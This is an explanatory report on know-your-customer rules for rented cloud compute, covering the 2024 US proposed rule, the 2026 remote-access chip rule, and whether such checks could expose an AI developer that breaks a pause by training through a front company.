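# Know-your-customer rules for cloud compute and front companies renting GPUs

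## How renting compute works and what a customer check is meant to catch

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud compute would require companies that rent out computing power to establish who their customers are, both before and while serving them. Some versions would also require those companies to report customers who train large AI models. Banks have had similar duties for decades, but the idea is newer in computing. US officials took it up mainly because foreign hackers rent American servers and because Chinese AI companies rent chips abroad that they are not allowed to buy. A more recent question is whether the same checks could help enforce a pause in AI development by exposing a company that has promised to stop training but continues under someone else's name.

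The US rules so far reflect the older concerns. On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule aimed at foreign malicious actors (the 2024 proposed rule). US cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to identify their customers, according to *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), a release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export-control agency. Stanciuc's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (2026) described how Chinese firms could still legally rent Nvidia chips in Thailand or Malaysia as late as August 2026. A second rule, in force since 19 November 2026 (the 2026 remote-access rule), targeted these rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant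 computing power to certain companies. It covers companies if they or their ultimate parents have their headquarters in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

### How companies rent AI chips

Developers train AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training a frontier model, meaning one at the edge of current capabilities, already took tens of thousands of these chips in 2024, placed close together and wired into one network. Few companies want to pay for a data center that large, so many rent. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of cloud companies as go-betweens for AI regulators, describes the usual arrangement, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the customer rents processing, storage or networks and runs its own software on them. An IaaS customer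 can therefore train any model it likes, while someone who uses a chatbot through a website only gets access to a finished model.

A customer may rent a virtual machine or a whole physical server, known as "bare metal". The provider's software can divide a physical server into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and assign them to one customer or to many. That software runs underneath everything the customer does. On bare metal, the customer is responsible for all the software on the server. As Heim and colleagues point out, the provider still controls the network in that case. It also knows how many servers it has supplied and how much electricity they use, but it has fewer ways to monitor activity inside them.

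For a large training run, a developer typically books a reserved cluster, which is a block of servers on a fast shared network, set aside for one customer for months or years. The servers can be virtual or bare metal. A reserved cluster is the easiest kind of rental to check because someone has to negotiate the contract. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that these contracts often state the total amount of computing power at the outset. When a customer adds capacity gradually instead, the provider has no comparable point at which to ask questions.

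Several companies can stand between a chip and the person using it. One may own the chips, perhaps as an investment, and lease them out. Another may own the building and supply power and cooling. A cloud provider runs the machines and sells access. A reseller rents computing power from that provider and rents it out to users or to other resellers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest cloud companies, often fill the first three roles themselves. The roles are more often split between firms at smaller GPU clouds, or neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, which mainly rent out AI chips.

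Each company in the chain has a contract with the next one but doesn't automatically learn about anyone further along. The firm that can read the power meter may know only that its customer is a reseller, while the reseller may know the user's name but never have seen the machines.

Regulators measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) that go into it. The similar-looking FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations a chip performs each second. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so, as Egan and Heim observe, they can convert an invoice into FLOP without looking at the customer's code or data. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and spends 40% of that capacity on useful work:

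10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours exactly. It has to estimate the 40%.

### The bank model

Egan and Heim list the duties that US law places on banks. A bank must have a programme for identifying customers, in which it collects their details and verifies them. It must assess how risky each customer is and examine the risky ones more closely. It must identify a company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever name is on its papers. It must then keep monitoring the account and report suspicious activity to the government.

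Egan and Heim propose nearly the same steps for computing. A provider renting out computing power above some threshold would collect the customer's company name, proof of incorporation and list of directors, check them against government registries, and identify the beneficial owners. It would ask what the computing power is for and, where relevant, who is renting it onward. It would then watch for use that does not fit the answer, such as signs of training from a customer who had said it was only running a finished model, and report customers who match a government-defined high-risk profile.

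A customer check looks for the owner because the company that signs the contract may not be the one that wants the service. A shell company is registered but has little or no business of its own. A front company may have a real business, with staff and revenue, but it acts for someone it does not disclose. A registry search that finds no office or employees gives reason to suspect a shell company, but the same search may find nothing wrong with a front company.

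The model has had mixed results for banks. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply, and so did evasion by customers. Decades later, shell companies were still causing trouble for the Treasury's financial-crime unit. By one estimate, US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022.

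Cloud companies would have an easier time in one respect, because very few customers rent at the scale of a frontier training run. Heim and colleagues think providers could therefore give each of these customers the scrutiny that banks reserve for their riskiest clients, up to commissioning an intelligence report on the customer's owners. But customers can fake much of what they tell a provider about themselves, including names, billing addresses and the apparent location of their computers. The provider's own record of which hardware they used and for how long is more reliable, because customers can hardly alter it.

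### A developer that pauses in public and trains in private

An AI company that has committed, or been ordered, to stop training or scaling its frontier models (a "paused developer") would still have money, research staff and the weights of its existing models, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained system. Inspectors and journalists would look first at its own data centres and usual cloud accounts, so it could pay another company to rent GPUs on its behalf and have its own staff train models on them. The other company would sign the contract and pay the invoices, so the provider's records would list that company as the customer.

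This case is hypothetical, and it differs from the ones KYC rules were written for. Egan and Heim's suggested warning signs include being on a sanctions list, links to a country of concern, funding of unclear origin, and a request for far more computing power than current models need. A respected American lab renting through an American software firm would not show the sanctions listing or the foreign links. It might not request unusual amounts of computing power either, since a developer that already has a strong model can train it further instead of starting from scratch.

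Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, explains why a company would take the risk: "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever carries on while the others pause could come out ahead. A fairly short hidden run might be enough. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks in 2026, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

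This kind of suspicion can prevent a pause from starting. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all labs to halt training runs for six months. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, no lab did, because none could be confident the others would follow. Anthropic has since written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

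The question became more pressing in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In November, Amodei argued for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but called an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Customer checks are only one candidate for such a tool. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) considers a pause unenforceable without control over the chip supply chain, including physical verification devices. Customer checks also can't catch a developer that trains secretly in its own building, because there is no customer to check. Heim and colleagues note that such a company would be monitoring itself.

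### Five things that must go right

For a KYC rule to reveal the paused developer's run, all of the following have to happen.

1. The rule covers the customer. A rule about foreign customers does not reach a domestic company that rents for a domestic lab.
2. Somebody finds the real owner. This is harder than reading an ownership chart. The paused developer may own no part of the front company and simply be its best-paying client, in which case a truthful list of beneficial owners leaves the developer out.
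3. The chain of resellers is visible. If the front company rents from a reseller, the provider that runs the machines may have only the reseller's name on file.
4. Somebody adds up the compute. The developer could spread its work over several accounts or providers so that each part stays below the size that triggers a check. Bank customers did the same once banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, a practice known as structuring.
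5. Somebody recognises the work as training. Serving a finished model to millions of users also takes a great many GPUs. Providers cannot normally read a customer's code or data, so they would have to rely on workload classification, which means inferring from outside signals, such as power use and network traffic, what kind of computing is going on.

If each of the five steps in such a chain worked four times out of five, independently of the others, all five would work about one time in three. In practice, the steps would not be independent. A provider that notices an enormous training run by an obscure consultancy has a good reason to find out who is behind it, so success at the fifth step can make up for a failure at the second. Knowing who the customer is helps less with finding out what the chips are being used for, because a paused developer still has users to serve and may rent thousands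 of GPUs for that purpose. It would struggle, though, to explain why it was serving them through a front company.

### Catching a run live or tracing it afterwards

A rule can be meant to catch the run in progress or to leave records that someone can follow later. Heim and colleagues similarly distinguish verification, in which the provider actively checks who its customers are and what they are doing, from record keeping, in which it stores information and hands it over when the law requires.

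Live detection is the harder of the two. The five steps have to succeed within the weeks or months that the run lasts, and cloud companies, which have no power to search an office or question a witness, have to carry out most of the work. But if live detection succeeds, the provider can still stop the run by cutting off the customer's access, which providers can already do whenever they choose.

Officials investigating later have more time than a provider checking a customer, and those with legal powers can demand records from several providers at once, trace who paid the front company and interview the engineers. They can then find the owner, work out which resellers were involved and add up the compute, even if no single provider could have done so at the time. But they need a reason to investigate. Heim and colleagues compare this to a selective tax audit, which might be triggered by credible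 evidence that someone has trained a sophisticated model. With a paused developer, that evidence might be a whistleblower's report or a product better than anything the company should have been able to build.

By then the model exists, and anyone who has its weights can copy them. An investigation can lead to penalties for the developer and perhaps force it to shelve the model, but the other labs can't recover the months they spent paused. Investigations therefore support a pause mostly by deterring developers, which works only if a developer expects to be caught and the penalty to outweigh the lead it would gain.

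Later investigation also depends on what records providers have kept. They store billing records anyway, which show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Detailed readings of power use and network traffic could help distinguish training a model from serving one, but providers have less use for these readings once the customer has paid. A rule that relies on later investigation would therefore need to say how long providers must keep them.

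## The 2024 US proposed rule, provision by provision

The 2024 proposed rule would have required cloud providers to keep identity files on foreign customers for at least two years after an account closed or the customer last used it. Commerce never put the rule into force, but its text shows in detail what a KYC duty for cloud computing could require. Little of it would have applied to an American developer that had promised to pause.

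### From hackers to AI training

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984, *Executive Order on Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. An executive order instructs federal agencies and needs a basis in the constitution or a statute. Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The emergency in this case concerned malicious cyber activity and dated from April 2015.

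According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), foreign hackers rented American servers, used them to steal data or attack critical infrastructure, and then quickly moved to new ones. They could also rent through foreign resellers that might not keep track of their customers, which made the hackers harder for investigators to identify. The order therefore told Commerce to propose regulations requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) invited comments that September. Commerce received 21 comments and took more than two years to publish a proposed rule.

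Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It also directed the department to make US providers ensure that their foreign resellers checked customers' identities. The January 2024 draft rule was written to carry out both this order and the earlier one.

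### Which companies and services it covers

The definition of IaaS covers much more than GPU clusters. It includes virtual machines and bare-metal servers, even when offered as a free trial. Commerce also reads it to include proxy services, content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites on servers near their readers) and the lookup services that translate web addresses into numerical ones. Selling domain names does not count, because the seller provides no computing resources.

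The identity checks have no minimum rental size, so a provider would have to identify a foreign customer who rented one small server as well as one who rented 10,000 GPUs. That makes sense against hackers, who can do a lot of damage from a single server. Egan and Heim's threshold, by contrast, would exempt nearly all cloud customers.

The duties apply to every "US person" that offers IaaS. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone located in the United States. US resellers also count as providers, though a reseller could agree with its supplier to adopt the supplier's procedures.

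The definition covers foreign branches of US companies, which are part of the parent company, but not foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies under local law. Commerce agreed with commenters who had argued in 2021 that including subsidiaries would go beyond Order 13984. Two American-branded data centres in the same foreign city could be subject to different rules, depending on whether each owner operated there through a branch or a subsidiary. A subsidiary that rented capacity from its American parent and resold it would still seem to meet the draft's definition of a foreign reseller.

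### What a provider would have to find out

Each provider would write a Customer Identification Program (CIP), a set of procedures for collecting and verifying identities. It would first have to establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, using reasonable diligence to test anyone's claim to be one. From foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners it would collect at least the following:

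- the full legal name, or every name under which a business operates or has operated;
- the address and the places from which the customer will use the service, plus, for a company, where it is incorporated and who its beneficial owners are;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet;
- an email address;
- a telephone number;
- the IP addresses (the numerical addresses of computers on the internet) from which anyone uses or manages the account, with the date and time of each access.

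Commerce left out national identity numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome and was not needed to establish identity. The list still went beyond industry practice in 2021, when commenters told Commerce that providers collected no uniform set of data but normally required an email address and a payment method.

Two items on the list could help identify a front company. Such a company can truthfully give its own name and address, but payment details might show that the money comes from elsewhere, and access records might show who is using the machines. Neither would be conclusive alone, because clients often pay for work done on their behalf and customers can disguise where they connect from.

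The draft defines a beneficial owner as an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the customer, or who exercises "substantial control" over it. Commerce asked the public how to define substantial control. That definition would matter more than the 25 percent threshold for a front company that shares no owners with the client it works for.

The provider would then verify these details until it could "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". It could use documents, other methods or both, and could fit its procedures to its own services and risks. If a company's documents left its identity in doubt, the provider would look into the people behind it, including whoever signed for the account. The CIP would also have to specify when the provider would refuse an account, restrict or monitor it while checks continued, or close it. Customers would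 have to notify the provider when they added beneficial owners, and the provider would recheck its information periodically.

A provider that had correctly identified a front company and its owners would have met this standard. The required details do not include what the customer wants the servers for or whether it is acting for someone else, both of which Egan and Heim's scheme covers.

Providers would have to keep files for two years containing each customer's identity details, the documents and methods used to verify them, and an explanation of how any discrepancy was resolved. The files would not have to include the number of chips a customer used, or readings of power and network traffic. An investigator could use them to identify a customer but would need other records to find out what the customer had rented.

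Providers would also have to certify to Commerce every year that their CIP was up to date, and describe the tools they used to verify customers and detect hacking and large training runs. They would list their foreign resellers and account for each foreign customer they had failed to verify, giving a date for cutting off access if the customer remained unverified. Commerce could demand a copy of any CIP, due within ten days, and request an audit. It expected to give companies a year to comply after it published a final rule.

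### Resellers, special measures and exemptions

A US provider could do business only with foreign resellers that had a CIP meeting the same standards. It would have to collect their CIPs and certify them to Commerce each year. If evidence emerged that a reseller was not following its CIP, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent hacking, the provider would have to act. Once it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship. The provider would become responsible for checks by foreign firms that Commerce could not easily inspect.

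The Secretary of Commerce could also order providers to refuse or restrict certain accounts under what the draft calls special measures. One kind would apply to customers in a country where a significant number of people offered or obtained US cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The other would apply to a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Before choosing one, the Secretary would consult other departments and consider the harm to American providers and legitimate business. A measure would expire after 365 days unless the Secretary extended it.

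The notice is inconsistent about when a special measure would start. Its preamble sets the start at 30 days after publication, while the text of the rule gives providers 180 days before they must act. A three-month training run could finish within those 180 days. The difference hardly matters for the paused developer, because a special measure depends on malicious cyber activity, which does not include secretly training a model.

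Providers could seek an exemption from the identification duties by setting up a programme to deter abuse. The programme would have to identify, detect and respond to warning signs of hacking, which the draft calls "red flags", and senior management would have to oversee it. In deciding whether to grant an exemption, the Secretary would consider whether the provider helped law enforcement and shared data with other companies in ways that protected privacy. An exempt provider would still have to report foreign customers' AI training, but it might have to decide which customers were foreign without the identification procedures meant to establish that.

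A company that broke the rule could face a civil penalty per violation of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. On a $100 million cluster contract, the maximum would be $200 million. Wilful violations would carry criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The rule would also prohibit deceiving Commerce "indirectly through any other person", which prosecutors might be able to use against a front company whose lies ended up in a provider's report.

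### The report on AI training

The draft's section on AI training comes closest to what a pause would need. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that a US provider, rather than the developer, report to Commerce whenever the provider had "knowledge" of a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of a foreign person" that could result in the training of a sufficiently capable AI model. A foreign reseller would report to its US provider, which would pass the report on.

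The duty to report would also cover several arrangements other than ordinary rentals. In one of the draft's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays part of the investment in computing credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train a large model. In another, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, and would have to report if, partway through, it has reason to believe that the model will be more capable than planned. If the American company keeps its machines in someone else's building, it would have to report the training, not the building's owner.

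In the proposed rule, "knowledge" has the same meaning as in US export controls. It includes both actual knowledge and "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer such awareness when a company consciously disregards what it knows or wilfully avoids finding out. A provider that had read a customer's plan for a giant training run could not plead ignorance because nobody had confirmed that the run had begun. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* observes that compliance staff who handle export controls and sanctions would recognise much of the rule's language.

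The standard does not make providers inspect what customers run, so a customer who rents bare metal and says little may leave its provider with few facts to disregard. Other parts of the draft give providers more reason to look. The annual certification has to describe how the provider detects large training runs, and the preamble treats a failure to report as a violation when the provider "knows or should know" of the transaction. Commerce also asked whether to adopt warning signs that would create a presumption of training, but it had not chosen any when it published the draft.

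A report would identify the foreign customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, using the same details as the identity check. It would estimate the number of operations in the training run, give its expected start and end dates, and name the main type of AI chip. It would also describe how the developer protected the model's weights, and any unauthorised access to weights or source code in the previous four years. A provider would not normally know most of these security details, so it would have to ask the customer.

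The provider would have 15 days to file, counted from the transaction or from the day it learned that the transaction was covered. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to the US provider, which would have to file with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Commerce could then demand more information, which would be due within 15 days. These deadlines are short enough for Commerce to learn of a long training run while it is under way. Even if a 90-day run began on the day of the transaction, a report through a reseller would be due with 60 days left. But the draft does not require the provider to stop the run or wait for approval, so Commerce would need some other power to end it.

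The draft also left open which models would count. They had to be able to aid or automate hacking, but the Secretary would set the technical test in later rules and could update it as the technology changed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could capture every sufficiently large AI model. Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations on a single large cluster until the Secretary decided. The 90-day run on 10,000 chips calculated earlier would use about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of that threshold.

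For a paused developer, the method of counting computing power would matter as much as the reporting threshold. The draft defines training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes further training of an existing model. It does not specify whether the computing power already used to train that model counts towards the threshold. If only the new run counted, a developer could substantially improve a frontier model without triggering a report.

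### The paused developer under the rule

How the rule would treat the test case depends mainly on nationality.

| Who is training | Who rents the servers | Identity check | Training report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developer | US company with only US owners, from a US provider | Only to establish that all are US persons | None |
| US developer | Foreign company, from a US provider | Full check of the company and its foreign owners | Yes, if the provider has knowledge and the model qualifies |
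| Foreign developer | The developer itself, from a US provider | Full check | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Foreign developer | US company with only US owners, from a US provider | Full check of the developer if the US company resells to it | Yes, if the provider knows whom the run is for and the model qualifies |
| Any developer | Any company, from a foreign provider's own servers abroad | None | None |

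An American lab that rents through an American software firm avoids the rule almost entirely. Once the provider has established that the firm and its beneficial owners are all US persons, the account falls outside the rule, and the provider doesn't have to verify anyone else or keep their details. Commerce also asked whether it should require secure deletion of data on accounts that belonged exclusively to US persons. That could have made it harder for an investigator to trace a hidden run afterwards than if there had been no rule.

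No one in this arrangement has to lie to the provider about ownership. Even if the provider discovered the arrangement, it would have nothing to report, because no foreign person was involved.

If a foreigner owned 25 percent of the software firm, or later acquired such a stake, the provider would then have to verify that person's identity and keep records of the account. It is less clear whether the stake would trigger a training report, since the firm would still be a US person training a model for an American client.

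If the American lab rents through a foreign company, the rule has more effect. The provider must verify the company and its foreign owners and, if the model qualifies, tell Commerce how large the training run is and when it should end. The report would still name the foreign company and its owners, not the lab, unless someone at the lab had substantial control over the company. But an official would see that a little-known foreign firm was training a frontier-scale model, and would have good reason to ask who was paying. If the foreign company openly resold the servers to the lab, the lab would be the reseller's customer and, as a US person, would need no verification. The reseller's own deal with the American provider might still count as a transaction by a foreign person.

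The draft works best against foreign developers, its intended target. A developer that rents directly has to identify itself, and its provider reports the training run. If the developer uses an American front company, the phrase "for, or on behalf of" still brings the transaction within the rule, and if the front company re-rents the servers, it becomes a US provider with its own duties. But the original provider can't report an arrangement it doesn't know about, and a front company trying to conceal its client is unlikely to send Commerce a report.

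The emergency powers behind both orders apply to threats that come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and Order 13984 authorises checks on foreign persons. Commerce would therefore have needed another legal basis to extend the rule to American labs, even if it kept the same forms and deadlines.

### Objections and costs

In 2021, most industry commenters who discussed burdens told Commerce that compliance would be expensive and that it should weigh the cost against the benefit to national security. Commerce acknowledged the cost but replied that each provider could design a CIP suited to its size and risks, that US resellers could use their suppliers' programs, and that exemptions were available. It refused to exempt small companies as a class because hackers could use their services too.

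Commerce estimated the total cost, with one-off costs spread over ten years, at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is so wide because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. For the low figure, it counted 25 providers selling directly to customers. For the high figure, it added all 1,812 firms that the Census Bureau listed as telecommunications resellers in 2020, while conceding that most of them would probably not resell cloud services. It could not count foreign resellers, since only the providers know who they are, and it left those resellers' own compliance costs out of the total.

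Some of the smaller figures look optimistic. Commerce allowed an average of 20 minutes to identify and verify a customer and keep the records, and another 20 minutes for a training report. Twenty minutes may be enough to verify an individual with a passport, but hardly enough for a company with several layers of owners, or for a report that covers a developer's security incidents over four years. The notice put the government's own cost at $409,200, but its inputs (500 notifications, two officials, ten hours each at $102.30 an hour) multiply to $1,023,000. Commerce had no monetary estimate of the benefits.

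These figures are of little use for estimating the cost of enforcing a pause, since a rule for frontier training would cover few customers but require much closer checks on each.

In 2021, some commenters asked that any rule comply with European and Californian data-protection law. Commerce replied that it had tried to require only information that those laws either do not protect or allow companies to collect under an exemption. The draft would also allow only employees who needed the files to access them. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, still wrote that it had "grave concerns" about the proposed rule's effects on companies, on users who value data privacy, and on US national security.

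The hardest objection to answer was that the rule might not work. In 2021 some commenters predicted that hackers would know how to avoid identity checks. Commerce recorded the point without answering it directly. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argued that flaws in the proposed measures would make them ineffective.

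Commenters also warned in 2021 that the threat of special measures might drive foreign customers to providers based in other countries. Commerce responded by requiring the Secretary to consider the competitive harm before imposing such measures. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called the identity checks an important step despite their limitations. But they recommended that Commerce hold back the AI reports until it had persuaded allies to adopt complementary rules. That advice applies even more to a pause, since a developer that wants to avoid a report needs only one country with enough GPUs and no such rule.

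### What remains of the rule

Commerce planned to finish the rule in 2024. *In-Transit Shipments, Import Restrictions, Export Controls Among New Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the department's 2024 agenda by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, listed a final version for December. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024) showed the rule at the final stage at the end of that month. The final rule did not appear, and on 20 January 2025 Trump returned to office and revoked Order 14110.

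The revocation of Order 14110 removed the instruction to collect AI training reports and to make providers police their foreign resellers. It left in place Order 13984, which Trump had signed. That order covers identity checks on foreign customers, record-keeping, special measures and exemptions. It also mentions foreign "sub-lessees", which might give Commerce some basis for regulating resellers' customers, but it contains nothing about AI training. Commerce could try to justify training reports under the emergency powers law alone, though this would be harder without a presidential instruction. The draft's formal statement of legal authority cites that law and Order 13984 but not Order 14110. The authority for identity checks also depends on the cyber emergency, which lapses unless the president renews it every year.

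After the change of government, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still classed the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) does not include it in its lists of proposed and final rules from the spring 2025 agenda, although it still lists a separate rule requiring reports on the development of advanced AI models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's account of the same agenda, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not list the cloud rule as either pending or withdrawn.

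The firm's 2026 summary, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, omits the cloud rule too, although it also covers long-term plans and completed rules. These summaries concentrate on international trade, so an omission proves little by itself, but the firm had included the rule in 2024. Commerce most likely shelved the draft without formally withdrawing it. A shelved proposal is not binding, and Commerce used export licences when it addressed rented chips again in November 2026.

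## Later rules and rival proposals

The 2024 proposed rule applied to American cloud companies. Commerce's November 2026 rule applies to chips, so it covers a Malaysian firm that rents out its own servers if those servers contain chips the US controls. Neither rule covers an American developer that rents through an American company. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal and a 2024 California bill, both written with AI risk in mind, did not have this gap because neither depended on the customer being foreign.

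### Why renting a chip was not an export

US export controls apply to goods, software and technical information that cross a border or change hands abroad. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an advisory opinion that these controls did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The bureau also held that foreigners could remotely use software on American servers without an export taking place, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

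The opinion became a problem for US policy after October 2022, when the US began restricting sales of advanced chips to China. In November 2023 the US began requiring a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever those companies operated. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur then needed a licence to buy advanced chips but could rent the same chips from a Malaysian data centre without one.

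The AI Diffusion Rule later raised doubts about whether the 2023 requirement still applied. The Biden administration issued the rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, in January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it. On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed that foreign subsidiaries still needed licences (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026). Its guidance did not require data centres to switch anything off. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance let "bona fide operators" keep using their chips until further notice but did not define the term.

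Commerce had already tried to reach some rentals through guidance. Under older controls, an exporter needs a licence for almost any product if it knows that the product will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in certain countries. On 13 May 2025, when Commerce announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also warned that these controls could apply to chips sold to foreign IaaS providers. An exporter might need a licence to supply a provider that it knew would train a model for a Chinese company, if the model was meant for one of those purposes.

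A companion document listed warning signs for sellers, including a customer that had received no advanced chips before October 2022 and a data centre that could not confirm it had the power, cooling and space to run the servers. These signs concern the cloud provider as a buyer of chips and are of little help in screening the provider's own customers. An established American software firm renting GPUs for a paused lab would show neither sign, since it buys no chips. Guidance also creates no new legal duty, although a seller that ignores a published warning sign will find it harder to claim ignorance later.

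*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) opened certain chip exports to China to case-by-case review in January 2026 and again addressed remote users. The exporter must certify that the US has enough of the product and that making more for China will not take factory capacity from American users. The recipient must have shown sufficient security procedures, and a third party must test the chips in the United States. The rule also calls for lists of remote users, which would give officials some idea of who uses the chips a buyer rents out. These lists cover the customers the buyer expects at the time of the application, who can change later. The requirement is part of an application to export chips to China, so it does not apply to an American lab that rents chips in the United States.

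### The 2026 remote-access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of the gap by adding section 744.24 to the export regulations. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, ships it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it will go into a data centre supplying significant computing power remotely to certain companies. The section does not redefine remote access itself as an export. Wiley Rein reads the rule as narrowing the bureau's 2009 position considerably without completely overturning it.

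Most of the chips in question are already installed, so a rule that covered only shipments would miss them. Export law also covers transfers within a country, which include a change in what an item is used for or who uses it, even if the item never moves. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts supplying significant computing power to a Chinese company, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that took no part in the original purchase.

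The November rule keeps the worldwide scope of the US claim to control advanced chips made abroad with American technology. It also removes an exemption that foreign companies can often use when a product contains only a small share of controlled American parts, so a foreign-made server with an American chip inside still falls under US control. These provisions give Commerce power over cloud companies that have no American owners, staff or offices, which the 2024 proposed rule could reach only as resellers of an American provider's services.

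#### The threshold and linked data centres

Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's computing power. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, and far below the tens of thousands of chips in a frontier training cluster. Sites that supply a few GPUs to a Chinese university or start-up would stay below the threshold, but a hidden frontier training run for a Chinese developer would far exceed it if the run took place at one site.

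TPP measures how fast chips can work, so a one-month rental and a three-year rental of the same chips count equally toward the threshold. The 10²⁶ operations in Order 14110, by contrast, were a total for a whole training run. A threshold based on speed is easier for a provider to apply because, before the customer runs anything, the provider knows how many chips it has allocated.

The rule also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider therefore cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one customer's work between two linked data centers. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether those sites might count as linked, and whether to separate the computing power they supply to Chinese customers from the rest.

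It is less clear whether several customers count together. The preamble refers in some places to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country and in others to "companies". If a site supplied 7 million TPP to each of two unrelated Chinese firms, it would be below the threshold if the firms were counted separately, as the singular suggests, but above it if they were counted together, as the plural suggests. Morrison Foerster says companies should comment on the threshold and the method of aggregation.

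#### Headquarters and hidden clients

Section 744.24 applies when the company receiving the computing power, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or a country in the export regulations' group D:5. That group contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. The test is simpler than the 25 percent ownership threshold in the 2024 proposed rule, because a provider can usually trace a chain of parent companies to a single headquarters. A Singapore company would not meet the test just because it had a large Chinese minority shareholder.

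The rule also applies without any ownership link, because it covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" a listed company. It therefore covers a Singapore firm that rents GPUs and lets a Chinese lab train on them, even if the lab owns none of the firm's shares. A truthful list of owners would not expose this kind of front company. However, the rule applies only if the exporter or data centre has "knowledge" of the front company's client, a term with the same broad meaning as in the 2024 proposed rule.

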